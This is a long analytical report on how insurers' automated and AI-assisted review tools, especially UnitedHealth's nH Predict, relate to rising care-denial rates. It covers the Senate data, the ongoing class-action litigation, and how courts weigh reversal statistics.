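EviCore can also save money without refusing anything. In 2019 it showed Vermont's Medicaid programme that requests for radiology scans had fallen by 16%, and requests for heart scans by 38% in a little over a year. An EviCore executive called this the "sentinel effect", in which doctors make fewer inappropriate requests when they know someone is checking. Doctors say they also give up on legitimate ones. Requests that doctors never make don't appear in the refusal rate or the reversal rate.

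After a denial, a doctor can also order a cheaper test. EviCore twice refused a heart catheterization for Little John Cupp, a 61-year-old welder from Ohio, so his doctor ordered a stress test, which EviCore approved. Cupp died of cardiac arrest about 36 hours after the test. Three of the four cardiology experts ProPublica consulted thought the original request was appropriate, while the fourth would have started with the stress test. A case like his would not appear in a review of only successful appeals.

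EviCore says that the most common reason for refusal is missing information from the doctor, but the deployer may sometimes be responsible for the gap. Plaintiffs suing Carelon, EviCore's largest competitor, alleged that the company had set its fax machines to accept only five to ten pages and then refused longer requests for lack of documentation. Carelon denied this and settled for $13 million in 2022 without admitting fault.

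### Cigna's batch refusals

In 2023 the same two newsrooms reported on PxDx, software that Cigna used to check bills for care that patients had already received. It compares the procedure on a bill with the diagnoses that Cigna accepts for it. When they don't match, a Cigna doctor can refuse the bill in a batch with others. Internal papers showed that Cigna's doctors refused more than 300,000 bills in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each, or about 100 hours in total.

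A doctor can't read a medical record in 1.2 seconds, so an appeal may have been the first time anyone looked at the patient's case. A high reversal rate would then mean that bills that failed an automatic check often turned out to be payable. The check might still work well for clear billing errors.

Company papers also included an estimate that only 5% of patients would appeal. An insurer might make this forecast to decide how many appeals staff to hire. It looks worse in a calculation of how much a new refusal rule will save, because the insurer is then counting on patients not to object.

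Cigna spokesperson Justine Sessions told KFF Health News that PxDx is a simple process that speeds up payment for common, relatively cheap tests and treatments. She said it isn't AI and that Cigna didn't use it for prior authorization. Her description is consistent with batch refusals, since the same check could clear matching bills for quick payment and send the others to a doctor. Policyholders sued Cigna over PxDx in California in 2023, but their claims about Cigna's intent are allegations.

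### Refusal rates before and after automation

*Refusal of Recovery* (2024), a report by the majority staff of the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations, gives the refusal rates of the three largest Medicare Advantage insurers over four years.

| Insurer and type of care | 2019 | 2020 | 2021 | 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UnitedHealth, nursing facility | 1.4% | 4.1% | 7.3% | 12.6% |
| UnitedHealth, rehabilitation | 43.6% | 41.8% | 55.4% | 71.4% |
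| UnitedHealth, long-term care hospital | 53.7% | 50.9% | 69.2% | 83.7% |
| Humana, nursing facility | 7.1% | 4.5% | 4.9% | 6.3% |
| Humana, rehabilitation | 55.4% | 42.3% | 49.5% | 51.3% |
| Humana, long-term care hospital | 57.3% | 39.9% | 49.5% | 61.4% |
| CVS, nursing facility | 18.8% | 19.0% | 18.0% | 19.7% |
| CVS, rehabilitation | 39.3% | 37.9% | 45.9% | 48.1% |
| CVS, long-term care hospital | 61.7% | 66.0% | 65.5% | 72.5% |

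UnitedHealth's refusal rate for nursing facility care rose ninefold between 2019 and 2022, as the number of refusals grew from about 3,000 to 34,000. Its refusal rate for all kinds of care rose only from 7.3% to 7.6%, so the change was almost invisible in the published totals.

The company was automating its reviews in the same period. In March 2021 it announced internally that naviHealth would take over care after hospital stays for its Medicare Advantage members. That spring, a UnitedHealth committee considered a model that approved some requests automatically and sent the rest to staff. According to the committee's minutes, early tests had made reviews faster, and refusals had increased because of evidence against approval that the original reviewers had missed. The committee tentatively approved the model the next month.

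That explanation may be correct. To check it, UnitedHealth would have needed to find out whether the model's users also noticed overlooked evidence *for* approval. One of the model's inputs was the existing refusal rate for each service, so if staff had refused a service too often, the model would be more likely to send them new requests for it, which they might refuse too. But the minutes don't connect this model specifically to nursing facilities, and staff still had to make the refusals.

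#### Testing the comparison

Refusal rates could have risen after automation for other reasons, especially during a pandemic. From March 2020 to May 2023, Medicare relaxed some admission rules, and insurers sometimes suspended prior authorization. CVS and Humana provide a rough control, since they faced the same pandemic and federal rules as UnitedHealth. Between 2019 and 2022, the nursing-facility refusal rate rose by 11.2 percentage points at UnitedHealth and 0.9 at CVS, and fell by 0.8 at Humana. The rehabilitation refusal rate rose by 27.8 points at UnitedHealth and 8.8 at CVS, and fell by 4.1 at Humana. Something specific to UnitedHealth probably explains most of its increase.

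It's less clear that naviHealth caused the increase. UnitedHealth's denial rate for nursing facilities had already nearly tripled in 2020, before naviHealth took over the work. The company also started from an unusually low rate, and its 12.6% in 2022 was still below CVS's 19.7%. It may have been catching up with its competitors, although that would also be a choice to deny more requests.

Humana had used naviHealth for some of this care since 2017, and its denial rate for nursing facilities never went above 7.1%. If Humana used the same software for the same decisions, the software alone can't explain UnitedHealth's 12.6%, and the two companies must have differed in their settings, instructions to staff or patients. The subcommittee's figures don't separate the requests that naviHealth handled for Humana, so this comparison is suggestive at best.

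UnitedHealth disputes part of the case against naviHealth. A January 2022 presentation described a naviHealth coordinator using its algorithm, nH Predict, to work out the best place for a hospital patient to recover. UnitedHealth told the subcommittee that the presentation was wrong if it implied that the algorithm decided admissions. It also said that nobody knew who had written the notes or for whom.

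#### Training people to refuse

The size of the increase in Humana's refusal rate for long-term care hospitals depends on the starting year. The subcommittee emphasises a 54% rise between 2020 and 2022, but the rate had fallen in 2020, during the pandemic, and in 2022 it was only 7% higher than in 2019.

The subcommittee links the rise to two Humana training sessions in late 2021, each with more than 120 reviewers. In both sessions, the correct answer to the sample case was refusal. One presentation described long-term care hospitals as "a high cost intervention" and encouraged reviewers to ask the patient's doctor a "surprise question". Humana's other training materials included some cases where approval was correct.

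The rate rose from 39.9% to 49.5% in 2021, almost entirely before the sessions, and then to 61.4% in 2022. The training could have contributed only to the second increase, and the end of pandemic measures may explain part of that. Still, Humana's materials show that a deployer can push its human reviewers towards refusal without changing any software. The subcommittee found no evidence on whether predictive software had contributed to the rise.

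In July 2026, members of the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations wrote to UnitedHealthcare that the inspectors' new reports "suggest that little has changed". That fairly describes nursing facilities, where the company's refusal rate hardly changed between 2022 and June 2024. Over the same period, the rate fell from 71% to 66% for rehabilitation and from 84% to 71% for long-term care hospitals, but both were still far above their 2019 levels.

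### What CVS counted as a mistake

CVS's papers describe software that the company developed in 2019 to predict which requests for hospital and other inpatient care its staff would approve, so that it could approve some of them automatically. CVS trained the model on older requests, then tested it on requests from October 2018 to April 2019 with two settings, "Maximize savings" and "Maximize auto-approvals".

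| Setting | "Mistake" rate | Projected result, Medicare Advantage |
|---|---|---|
| Maximize savings | 1.5% | Gain of about $3.6 million |
| Maximize auto-approvals | 2.1% | Loss of more than $400,000 |

Automatic approval saves staff time, but CVS has to pay for any care its reviewers would have refused. CVS called such an approval a "mistake" and subtracted its cost from the savings. The two settings differed by 0.6 percentage points, which cost more than $8 million across nearly half a million requests.

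The calculation had no entry for wrongful refusals. The software could only approve a request or leave it for a person, so it couldn't wrongly refuse one itself. But CVS treated its reviewers' decisions as the correct answers. If they had wrongly refused a request that the software would have approved, CVS counted the approval as a mistake. A model built this way will reproduce the reviewers' strictness, and the company's accuracy figures won't show this.

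The mistake rate was 5.2% for care after a hospital stay and 0.5% for ordinary hospital admissions. A later presentation suggested automatically approving 12.2% of Medicare Advantage requests overall but only 2.0% of those for care after a hospital stay. CVS said it didn't use these models to decide admissions during the years the subcommittee studied. It introduced one in May 2023, only for nursing facilities, and said it had kept trying to approve more requests automatically.

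#### The value of refusing

CVS knew that refusing requests saved far more money than approving them automatically would. In October 2022 it estimated that automatically approving up to 174,000 inpatient requests would save at most $13.3 million in staff costs, or about $76 each. Its 225,000 refusals had saved $2.5 billion, or about $11,100 each. These figures cover all of its insurance business, and the subcommittee estimated that Medicare Advantage accounted for about $1.1 billion of the $2.5 billion.

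Some of those savings were legitimate, because insurers are supposed to refuse care that patients don't need. If 13% of the refusals were wrongful, the rate inspectors found in their audit of refusals from 2019, about $140 million of the $1.1 billion came from care that CVS should have paid for. This figure is an illustration, since the audit also covered other insurers and other kinds of care.

According to an agenda from March 2022, CVS had considered requiring prior authorization less often but put the plan aside because the lost savings were "too large to move forward". The agenda shows that money influenced how much care CVS chose to review, but not that CVS refused care knowing that patients were entitled to it.

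In April 2021 CVS managers also gave a team about a week to identify $19.5 million in savings for Medicare in 2022. One of the team's ideas was Post-Acute Analytics, an AI system that monitored patients in nursing facilities. CVS first expected it to save $10–15 million over three years, and by November had raised the projection to $77.3 million. If the system succeeded, CVS planned to create a medical review team and judge that team partly by how much it reduced stays in nursing and rehabilitation facilities. The company ended the programme in 2023.

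The refusal rates in the table barely reflect this activity. CVS's rate for nursing facilities rose only from 18.8% to 19.7%, but because requests increased by 62%, its refusals rose from about 22,000 to 37,000. These figures count only refused admissions, so a system that shortened stays would not have affected them.

### Predicting who will appeal

In December 2022, UnitedHealth staff met to discuss how AI could help naviHealth. A director wrote that their goal was to make the correct decision early and avoid appeals and reversals. According to an email about a follow-up meeting in January 2023, the company had experienced "a high level of appeals and appeal overturn rates" for care after a hospital stay.

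That email shows that at least some of UnitedHealth's staff knew about the high reversal rate 17 months before June 2024, when the company reversed 99.7% of appealed nursing-facility refusals. If most of those reversals corrected real errors, the email is good evidence that UnitedHealth tolerated the errors.

Staff also seem to have been trying to fix the problem. About 15% of naviHealth's requests arrived through an older UnitedHealth portal without naviHealth's checklist of required information, and a project to combine the two systems was under way. If missing information was the main cause of reversals, they should have been more common among requests from the older portal. UnitedHealth could have checked this with its own records.

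Staff also asked whether machine learning could flag requests similar to those that patients had appealed, so that the company could change its reviews. This could be a sensible way to find errors if the company then corrected similar refusals for everyone. More worryingly, the subcommittee raised the possibility that UnitedHealth might take extra care only with patients likely to appeal.

In the invented audit from earlier, patients appealed 180 of 1,000 refusals and the insurer reversed 171. Another 180 patients were wrongly refused but didn't appeal. If the insurer had predicted the 171 reversals perfectly and approved those requests from the start, patients would have appealed only nine refusals and lost all of them. The reversal rate would have fallen from 95% to zero, but the 180 wrongly refused patients who didn't appeal would have been no better off.

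An auditor could check whether an insurer's decisions depended on the predicted chance of an appeal by comparing patients with similar medical needs but different predicted chances. If the insurer approved more of those who were likely to appeal, ordinary model error would not easily explain the difference. The emails show that staff discussed the idea, but don't show that UnitedHealth put it into practice. CVS also planned a model to predict the number of appeals and called it a "top priority" in March 2020, but never introduced it.

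Humana focused on defending its refusals. In 2019 one of its medical directors revised the letters explaining why it had refused to cover rehabilitation or a stay in a long-term care hospital. He wrote that the criteria for long-term care hospitals were among the biggest reasons Humana could "uphold a denial on appeal". The subcommittee found that his changes generally made the letters clearer and stated the criteria accurately, so they could have helped patients too.

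A Humana training presentation also warned staff that losing before the independent reviewer affects the company's star rating. KFF had suggested that this gives insurers a reason to concede appeals, but an insurer can also respond by writing refusals that are easier to defend. In June 2024 Humana reversed only 14% of its appealed refusals for rehabilitation, so it doesn't seem to have been conceding those cases freely.

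### Paying contractors from the savings

The government has adopted a payment arrangement similar to EviCore's risk contracts. In January 2026, CMS began a pilot called WISeR (Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction) in six states. Technology companies use AI to help review requests for certain services in traditional Medicare, including some skin substitutes and nerve stimulators, and CMS pays them a share of the spending they prevent.

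A contractor paid 10% of the savings would earn $500 for refusing a $5,000 procedure if the refusal stood. It would earn nothing for approving the procedure, even if approval was correct. As with an insurer, its gain from a wrongful refusal depends mostly on whether anyone contests it.

CMS requires a human clinician to make each refusal, bases the contractor's pay partly on measures of quality, and lets doctors resubmit a refused request as often as they like. These safeguards help most if CMS regularly examines refusals that nobody contested, because a human reviewer who works for the contractor that owns the software shares its financial interest.

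Resubmission also makes WISeR's reversal rate difficult to compare with Medicare Advantage's. A doctor who resubmits a refused request and wins has effectively overturned the refusal without a formal appeal. If 80 of 100 refused requests succeed on resubmission, and doctors formally appeal ten of the others and win two, the official reversal rate would be 20%, even though 82 of the 100 refusals were overturned. A regulator would need to count both routes to see how often the contractor's first decision changed.

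### UnitedHealth's reviews of itself

UnitedHealth has commissioned outside reviews of its practices, most recently in November 2026. FTI Consulting and Rubrum Advising examined how its insurance arm develops medical policies, along with nine sample policies. In *A message from our CEO*, chief executive Steve Hemsley reported that clinical research supported all nine. The reviewers recommended better documentation and clearer, more consistent policies.

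As Pifer Parduhn pointed out, the review didn't examine how the company applies its policies to patients. This matters particularly for care after a hospital stay because, according to the subcommittee, insurers usually judge requests for nursing facilities and rehabilitation by criteria in Medicare's own manual. UnitedHealth's policies could therefore be excellent even if its staff or contractors misapplied the manual.

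An earlier review, published in December 2025, dealt more directly with the decisions. According to UnitedHealth Group's *Care Services Management Report and Context*, FTI examined 62 audits by outside regulators of the company's Medicare, Medicaid and commercial insurance. FTI found that the Medicaid and commercial plans fully complied with accreditation benchmarks. The company's summary gives no such figure for Medicare. Healthcare Dive reported that the first set of reviews found no "smoking gun" but did identify continuing problems in how UnitedHealthcare reviews and approves care.

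An independent check of a random sample of refusals could reveal errors that regulators didn't look for and that re-reading their audits would miss. InsuranceNewsNet's *UnitedHealth Group avoids shareholder vote on coverage denial audits* describes two shareholder proposals, one for a report on the harm from refused or delayed care and another for outside audits of refusals. Neither went to a vote at UnitedHealth's 2025 meeting.

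Patients who sue may have another way to obtain the missing records. In Law360's *3 Ways Policyholders Can Challenge AI Claims Handling*, lawyers at Cohen Ziffer advise policyholders to ask courts for the data insurers used to train their AI. They add that software designed to optimise payouts may support a bad-faith claim against an insurer. A court can also order a company to hand over thresholds, staff targets and internal emails.

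## The lawsuit over UnitedHealth's nH Predict

The claim that UnitedHealth's software is wrong 90% of the time comes from a lawsuit, Estate of Lokken v. UnitedHealth Group. In November 2023, the families of two Wisconsin patients who had died sued UnitedHealth and naviHealth in federal court in Minnesota. They alleged in their *Class Action Complaint* (2023) that the companies used an AI model called nH Predict in place of medical professionals, knowing it had "a 90% error rate". UnitedHealth replied that the complaint "has no merit", according to the Star Tribune's *Lawsuit accuses UnitedHealth Group of using faulty AI*.

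One of the patients was Gene Lokken, who broke his leg and ankle in May 2022, at age 91. UnitedHealth paid for his nursing-facility care from 1 to 20 July, then said more days weren't medically necessary. His family appealed without success and paid $12,000–14,000 a month until he died a year later. The case now has eight plaintiffs. They want to represent every member of UnitedHealth's Medicare Advantage plans who has lost benefits because of nH Predict since November 2019.

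### What nH Predict estimates

The *First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2024) describes nH Predict as comparing a patient's diagnosis, age, living situation and physical function with those of similar patients in a database of six million, then estimating how long the patient will need care and giving a target discharge date.

UnitedHealth describes the tool in much the same way. UnitedHealth Group filed a sworn declaration from Allysia Druga, naviHealth's vice president of clinical operations, with its *Defendants' Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs' Motion to Compel Discovery Responses* (2026). Druga says nH Predict also estimates how much function the patient will regain, how much therapy and help at home they will need, and how likely they are to return to hospital. It uses data only from stays in skilled nursing facilities.

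An estimate based on past stays may differ from what Medicare covers. If insurers cut some of those stays short, the estimate will also be too short. Even without this problem, it would be too short for patients who recover slowly, whom Medicare can cover for up to 100 days if they still need skilled care.

### The 1% target

The harm from a short estimate depends on how closely staff must follow it. KFF Health News' *Care Denials By UnitedHealth Were Driven By Algorithms, Staff Allege* says that on the day the families sued, the health news outlet STAT reported that UnitedHealth had pressed its medical staff to end payments in line with the algorithm. STAT's account of its reporting, in the Online Journalism Awards' *Denied by AI*, describes an overall target of keeping stays within 1% of the days the algorithm projected and says employees risked dismissal if they didn't follow the predictions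 closely. STAT's reporters relied on internal sources, confidential company documents and court records, according to the Goldsmith Awards' *Denied by AI*. UnitedHealth and naviHealth told them repeatedly that the algorithm was only a guide.

The word "overall" matters because the average stay across many patients can fall within 1% of the prediction without pressure on anyone. Suppose nH Predict gives every patient 15 days, and actual stays average 15 days with a standard deviation of eight. Across 10,000 patients, the average stay would fall within 1% of the prediction (less than four hours) about 94% of the time. For a single employee with 50 patients, it would do so only about one time in ten.

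The target could therefore be a reasonable check on the tool's accuracy across the whole company. But if managers applied it to individual employees, few could meet it consistently without fitting patients' stays to the predictions. The plaintiffs allege that managers did this and disciplined or dismissed employees who deviated. If that is true, the target is good evidence of tuning, because the deployer chose it and it left staff little room to cover longer stays for patients who recovered slowly.

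### Where the 90% and the 0.2% come from

The plaintiffs use three percentages, which cover different decisions.

| Allegation | Source given | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| More than 90% of refusals are reversed | None | Internal appeals and hearings before judges, with no years given |
| More than 80% of prior authorization refusals are reversed on appeal | A senator's statement at a 2023 hearing | Prior authorization |
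| About 0.2% of refusals are appealed | KFF's figures for 2021 | Plans that people buy for themselves on HealthCare.gov |

The plaintiffs alleged the 90% reversal rate "upon information and belief", a phrase lawyers use for something their clients believe but can't yet prove. They wrote that more than 90% of refusals are reversed, but presumably meant 90% of appealed refusals. Read literally, their claim contradicts the 0.2% appeal rate, since a refusal can't be reversed on appeal unless the patient appeals.

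That still isn't an error rate for all refusals, but the plaintiffs' lawyers wrote of "a known error rate of 90%" in the *Plaintiffs' Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants' Motion to Dismiss* (2024).

The plaintiffs' 90% reversal rate covers internal appeals and judges' hearings, but leaves out the appeals most relevant to nH Predict. Most of the plaintiffs lost coverage partway through a stay, and people in that position appeal to a quality improvement organisation, not to the insurer. Four of the plaintiffs filed nine such first-level appeals between May 2023 and February 2024, and won three. Nine appeals are far too few to estimate a rate, and people who lost are more likely to sue. But these results are closer to the 48% that Acentra reported for Medicare Advantage than to 90%.

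Glennette Kell's case shows that an outside reviewer's decision can change. Surgeons had fixed her leg in a metal frame, and she couldn't walk. In late September 2023, an outside review organisation found that ending her nursing care was not appropriate. UnitedHealth had already sent another notice, and on 10 October the same review organisation decided that she no longer needed the care. The frame stayed on until November. A count of reversals would record one appeal won and one lost, but neither result settles whether she was entitled to stay.

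The plaintiffs also allege that when a case reaches a judge, UnitedHealth usually doesn't defend it, or agrees to pay. If so, many of the reversals at that stage are concessions, which further weakens the 90% figure as evidence.

The 0.2% figure comes from *Claims Denials and Appeals in ACA Marketplace Plans in 2021* (Pollitz, Lo and colleagues, 2023), which covers marketplace plans, not Medicare Advantage. Consumers appealed 90,599 of more than 48 million denied claims, or about 0.19%. Only about 2% of the reasons insurers gave for denials concerned medical necessity. Insurers upheld 59% of the appealed denials, so they reversed about 41%, less than half the rate the plaintiffs allege for UnitedHealth. KFF's *Claims Denials and Appeals in ACA Marketplace Plans in 2023* reports a similar pattern, with fewer than 1% of denials appealed and 56% of those upheld.

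The earlier calculation of the lowest possible error rate therefore combined two different groups of people when it multiplied the 90% by the 0.2%. With the 18% appeal rate for nursing-facility refusals in June 2024, a 90% reversal rate would make that minimum about 16% instead of 0.18%. The correction helps the plaintiffs on the error rate but weakens their claim that almost nobody appeals.

The 90% figure may be roughly right for prior authorization, since UnitedHealth reversed nearly all appealed nursing-facility denials in June 2024. Even then, it would not measure how often nH Predict is wrong.

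### UnitedHealth's defence

UnitedHealth gave its fullest answer in February 2026, saying that only doctors refuse care, after reviewing each patient's records against Medicare's criteria. Its 2,000 or so other reviewers, mostly nurses and therapists, can approve care. When they can't establish that care is medically necessary, they send the case to one of about 122 doctors, whom naviHealth calls medical directors.

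Druga says that nH Predict helps staff plan a patient's discharge so that they can, for example, arrange home care or order safety equipment in time. It also helps them choose when, during the stay, to review whether the patient still needs the facility. The care coordinator, the employee handling the case, ultimately chooses the review date.

Until May 2023, reviewers also ran an nH Predict report whenever they sent a nursing-facility prior authorization request to a doctor. The company's lawyers wrote that the doctors never relied on the tool to refuse such requests, and cited Druga's declaration. She swore more narrowly that naviHealth doesn't use the tool to refuse care, that doctors apply Medicare's criteria, and that naviHealth no longer runs the reports. She didn't explain what doctors did with the reports between 2019 and 2023, or why naviHealth stopped producing them.

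Even if every doctor ignores nH Predict, the tool could affect refusals by changing how often doctors review a case. If each review carries a 5% chance of wrongly ending coverage, a patient whose coordinator schedules three reviews has about a 14% chance of wrongly losing coverage, and a patient with seven reviews has about a 30% chance. A prediction of a short stay could lead a coordinator to schedule reviews earlier and more often, and the doctor who signed the refusal might never know why the case came up for review that day.

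Coordinators decide which cases doctors see, so the 1% target matters even if, as UnitedHealth says, coordinators don't refuse care. The company gave that as a reason it shouldn't have to hand over their performance measures. A coordinator under pressure to match the prediction could send a doctor every patient who was about to exceed it, much as EviCore's cut-off could send more requests to its reviewers.

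#### What the defence implies for the June 2024 figures

If Druga's account is correct, nH Predict played no part in the nursing-facility requests that naviHealth refused in June 2024. The 97% reversal rate for those refusals and naviHealth's above-average refusal rate would then not be evidence about nH Predict. They are still evidence about naviHealth, whose reviewers and doctors made the decisions with or without the tool.

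UnitedHealth's refusal rates also suggest that nH Predict wasn't the main cause of its refusals to admit patients. If the reports had been persuading doctors to refuse, we'd expect refusals to fall after naviHealth stopped running them in May 2023, but UnitedHealth's refusal rate for nursing facilities was about the same in June 2024 as in 2022. Druga also says that naviHealth doesn't use the tool for rehabilitation or long-term care hospitals, so something else must explain why UnitedHealth's refusal rates for both rose sharply between 2019 and 2022.

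However, doctors may have kept refusing the same kinds of patient out of habit after the reports stopped, or another change may have offset the effect. STAT's account also describes secret rules that kept some patients, including people with cognitive impairment, from getting rehabilitation at all. Such rules could produce many refusals without any prediction of how long a patient would stay. The admissions figures also don't measure how nH Predict affects patients already in a facility, where naviHealth still uses it.

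Druga states in the declaration that naviHealth began working for UnitedHealth's plans in July 2019, long before the March 2021 announcement that naviHealth would take over care after hospital stays. This counts against UnitedHealth because naviHealth was already handling some of the work when the company's nursing-facility refusals jumped in 2020, and could have contributed to the increase.

### What the court has decided

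UnitedHealth first asked the court to dismiss the case because none of the plaintiffs had completed Medicare's appeals process. Under a requirement called exhaustion, patients normally have to take a benefits dispute through every level of that process, up to the Medicare Appeals Council, before they can sue.

In his *Memorandum Opinion and Order* (2025), Judge John Tunheim of the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota agreed that the requirement applied, because the dispute arose from denied benefits. But he waived it for two reasons. The first was irreparable injury. Patients had to pay for their own care or go without it while they appealed, and paying the benefits later couldn't undo a worsened injury or a death.

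His second reason was that further appeals would be futile. The plaintiffs alleged that UnitedHealth sent a new refusal whenever a patient won an appeal, and paid the few claims that got near the end of the process. One plaintiff, Jackie Martin, won two appeals in May 2023, received a new refusal four days after each win, and didn't appeal the last one. If the allegations are true, hardly anyone could complete the process. A judge has to assume at this stage that they are true, so the ruling is not a finding that UnitedHealth did these things.

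Tunheim then dismissed five of the seven claims, including those for bad faith and unfair business practices, because federal Medicare law overrides state law on the same subject. Deciding these claims would have required him to judge whether UnitedHealth's coverage decisions were reasonable, which Medicare's rules already govern.

The claims for breach of contract and breach of the implied duty of good faith survived. UnitedHealth told members in its plan documents that its "Clinical Services Staff and Physicians" make decisions about their care. The court can judge whether the company kept that promise without deciding what Medicare covers. In June 2025, Tunheim confirmed that the contract claims were limited to breaches of the plan documents.

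The 90% reversal rate matters much less to the case than it did to the publicity, because the case is about whether UnitedHealth broke a promise that doctors would decide. UnitedHealth could keep that promise even if its doctors wrongly refused every request, and could break it by letting an accurate algorithm decide alone. The plaintiffs might therefore win without showing that UnitedHealth refused care they were entitled to, and a loss wouldn't show that its refusals were correct.

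#### September 2025 and March 2026

UnitedHealth next asked to split the exchange of documents into two stages. The first would cover only whether nH Predict had replaced doctors in the named plaintiffs' nursing-facility cases. The company planned to ask for judgment in its favour after that stage. In September 2025 the magistrate judge handling the evidence refused, so from the beginning both sides had to gather evidence about everyone the plaintiffs hope to represent.

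In March 2026 the court decided which documents UnitedHealth must produce. Under the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order* (2026), the company has to hand over documents on:

- how nH Predict works, the goals of its design, its expected benefits, and whether its designers meant it to replace doctors' decisions
- UnitedHealth's 2020 purchase of naviHealth, where they concern care after a hospital stay or projected savings on it
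- the performance targets, pay and discipline of care coordinators and medical directors who make recommendations about such care
- reviews of nH Predict by UnitedHealth's AI Review Board
- government investigations into its use of AI to decide claims for such care

UnitedHealth had objected to producing anything from before July 2019, when it began using nH Predict. The court ordered it to produce its policies from 2017 onwards, because changes in practice could be circumstantial evidence that UnitedHealth broke its contracts. The judge cited the Senate report on rising refusals as one reason to look at the earlier period.

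The court did not require UnitedHealth to produce nH Predict's source code, data, rules or the medical guidelines behind it. That is understandable in a contract case about who made the decisions, but it rules out rerunning past cases with different settings, which would be the clearest test of tuning. The court also denied requests for the company's overall revenue and profits, and for documents on rehabilitation and long-term care hospitals, where the evidence indicated that UnitedHealth doesn't use the tool.

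### What the documents could show

UnitedHealth argues that seeking profit isn't bad faith. Savings alone also wouldn't prove that the company tuned the tool against patients, since a tool that helps a patient go home safely two days sooner saves money too. The table shows what evidence would distinguish these two sources of savings.

| Documents | Would point to tuning | Would point away from it |
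|---|---|---|
| Design papers and savings forecasts | Savings that depend on ending care patients still qualify for | Savings from better discharge planning, with checks on patients' health afterwards |
| Staff targets and discipline | Penalties for exceeding the prediction, even with a documented medical need | No individual target, or routine exceptions for medical need |
| Doctors' training and instructions | Advice to treat the predicted date as the end of coverage | Instructions to decide without the prediction |
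| AI Review Board papers | Warnings about wrongful refusals, with no change | Tests for such refusals, followed by repairs |
| Patients' records | Coverage ending on the predicted date although the patient has got worse | Coverage continuing past the date for patients who still qualify |

The papers on staff targets and the patients' records would be most useful together, because a strict-sounding target might have no effect and a pattern in the records might have an innocent cause. Both objections would be much weaker if managers punished staff for patients' long stays and coverage then ended on the predicted date for patients who still qualified. Review Board papers that contained warnings but no instructions to refuse coverage would be better evidence that the company tolerated errors than that it tuned decisions against patients.

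An accurate prediction will match many actual stays even if it doesn't influence coverage. With the standard deviation of eight days used above, about 10% of stays would end within a day of the prediction by chance. If 60% of UnitedHealth's stays did, the prediction was probably influencing when coverage ended. UnitedHealth could reply that coordinators schedule reviews around the predicted date, so more refusals fall near it. Doctors could test this by looking at patients who had an infection or a fall after nH Predict made its estimate. If coverage for these patients ended as close to the original date as it did for everyone else, scheduling alone would be a weak defense.

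UnitedHealth says it offered the plaintiffs the records of a random sample of the people they want to represent, and that the plaintiffs never replied. Such a sample would be better evidence than any figure in the complaint, and it could help either side. If doctors found that nearly everyone in the sample had stopped qualifying for care, it would be hard to argue that nH Predict was cutting stays short.

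The case should be ready for trial around 6 December 2027, according to the schedule Elkins (2026) set in *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order*. The plaintiffs have until 31 December 2026 to ask the court to let them represent the whole group. Both sides have until March 2027 to finish gathering facts and until 29 July to ask for a ruling without a trial. If they settle before trial, many of the documents may never become public.

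### The case against Humana

Two Humana members, JoAnne Barrows and Susan Hagood, filed a similar suit in Kentucky in December 2023. Their *Class Action Complaint* (2023) alleges that Humana uses nH Predict to override patients' doctors despite knowing that the predictions are highly inaccurate. Both sides were still filing arguments in the Kentucky case after the Minnesota court had ruled, according to Georgetown Law's *Declaratory and injunctive relief enjoining claim handling practices*. Because this case involves another deployer of the same tool, lawyers could check whether similar patients with the same predictions kept their coverage longer at one company than at the other, and compare what each company told its staff to do with the prediction.

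## Individual determination in law and the weight courts give reversal statistics

A court could decide the contract claims against UnitedHealth without finding out how many of its refusals were wrong, because the claims concern who made the decisions. Much of the law on public benefits similarly concerns how decisions are made. It requires an individual determination, meaning that whoever refuses a benefit must consider the facts of the claimant's case, not only a prediction or rule about similar people.

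Suppose software predicts that patients with a certain fracture need 15 days of nursing care. An insurer stops paying for 1,000 of them on day 15 without reading their charts, and 980 turn out to have been ready to leave. Its error rate is only 2%, but it has made 1,000 decisions without considering anyone's condition. Another insurer that reads every chart and gets 10% of its decisions wrong has a higher error rate, but it did consider each patient.

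An auditor could establish, without counting errors or appeals, that nobody opened the charts. That would show that the insurer had let a prediction determine the outcome, though not that it had chosen day 15 to save money. The deployer makes that choice, however good or bad the model is.

### A hearing before payments stop

In *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970), the U.S. Supreme Court reviewed New York City's practice of stopping welfare payments after an informal review and offering a full hearing only later. The Court held that constitutional due process required a hearing before payments stopped, because people with no other income couldn't support themselves while they waited.

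Recipients had to be able to dispute both the facts and the "misapplication of rules or policies to the facts of particular cases". The official had to base the decision only on the legal rules and the evidence at the hearing, give reasons, and say which evidence they had relied on. Nobody who had taken part in the original decision could review it.

The city argued that stopping payments first saved time and expense because most people accepted the end of their payments without a challenge. The Court gave more weight to the risk to people who still qualified. Elsewhere, the opinion quoted an article on welfare saying that an appeal takes a degree of "security, awareness, tenacity, and ability" that few dependent people have. That is a good reason not to read a low appeal rate as agreement.

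Due process restrains government bodies, but private insurers are bound mainly by statutes, regulations and contracts, even when public money pays for the care.

### Three reversal rates in *Mathews v. Eldridge*

Six years later the Court had to decide how much reversal statistics prove. George Eldridge had received disability benefits for chronic anxiety and a bad back. The government stopped the payments after a state agency concluded from his medical records that he had recovered. He argued that he should have had a hearing first.

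The Court weighed what Eldridge stood to lose, the risk of error under the existing procedure and how far a hearing would reduce it, and the cost to the government. Reversal rates bear on the risk of error, so both sides supplied them. The opinion, which LSU Law reproduces, mentions three reversal rates.

| Reversal rate | What it covers |
|---|---|
| 58.6% | Cases that people lost on reconsideration and then appealed |
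| 12.2% | All refusals, appealed or not, that were reversed at any stage |
| 3.3% | All refusals that were reversed after the reconsideration stage |

All three figures could describe the same 1,000 refusals. The agency would reverse about 89 on reconsideration, and later reviewers would reverse another 33, for a total of 122. If those 33 were 58.6% of the cases that went past reconsideration, only about 56 people took their case that far.

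The Court said that Eldridge's supporters had overstated the problem by citing only the 58.6% reversal rate, and that a fair assessment needed the error rate across all refusals. It was right to use all refusals as the denominator, but the 12.2% it gave as the error rate is only the appeal rate multiplied by the reversal rate. If many wrongly refused people did not appeal, the true error rate was higher.

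The true error rate may also have been lower, because claimants could add evidence at every stage. In the 1973 fiscal year, 30–40% of appealed cases involved a new medical examination, so some reversals probably reflected facts that the first official never had. The Court wrote that "bare statistics" rarely measure the fairness of a procedure well. It called the figures relevant but "certainly not controlling", and ruled that Eldridge had no right to a hearing before his payments stopped.

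AHIP's argument about late paperwork in Medicare Advantage is much the same, but it comes without a comparable figure.

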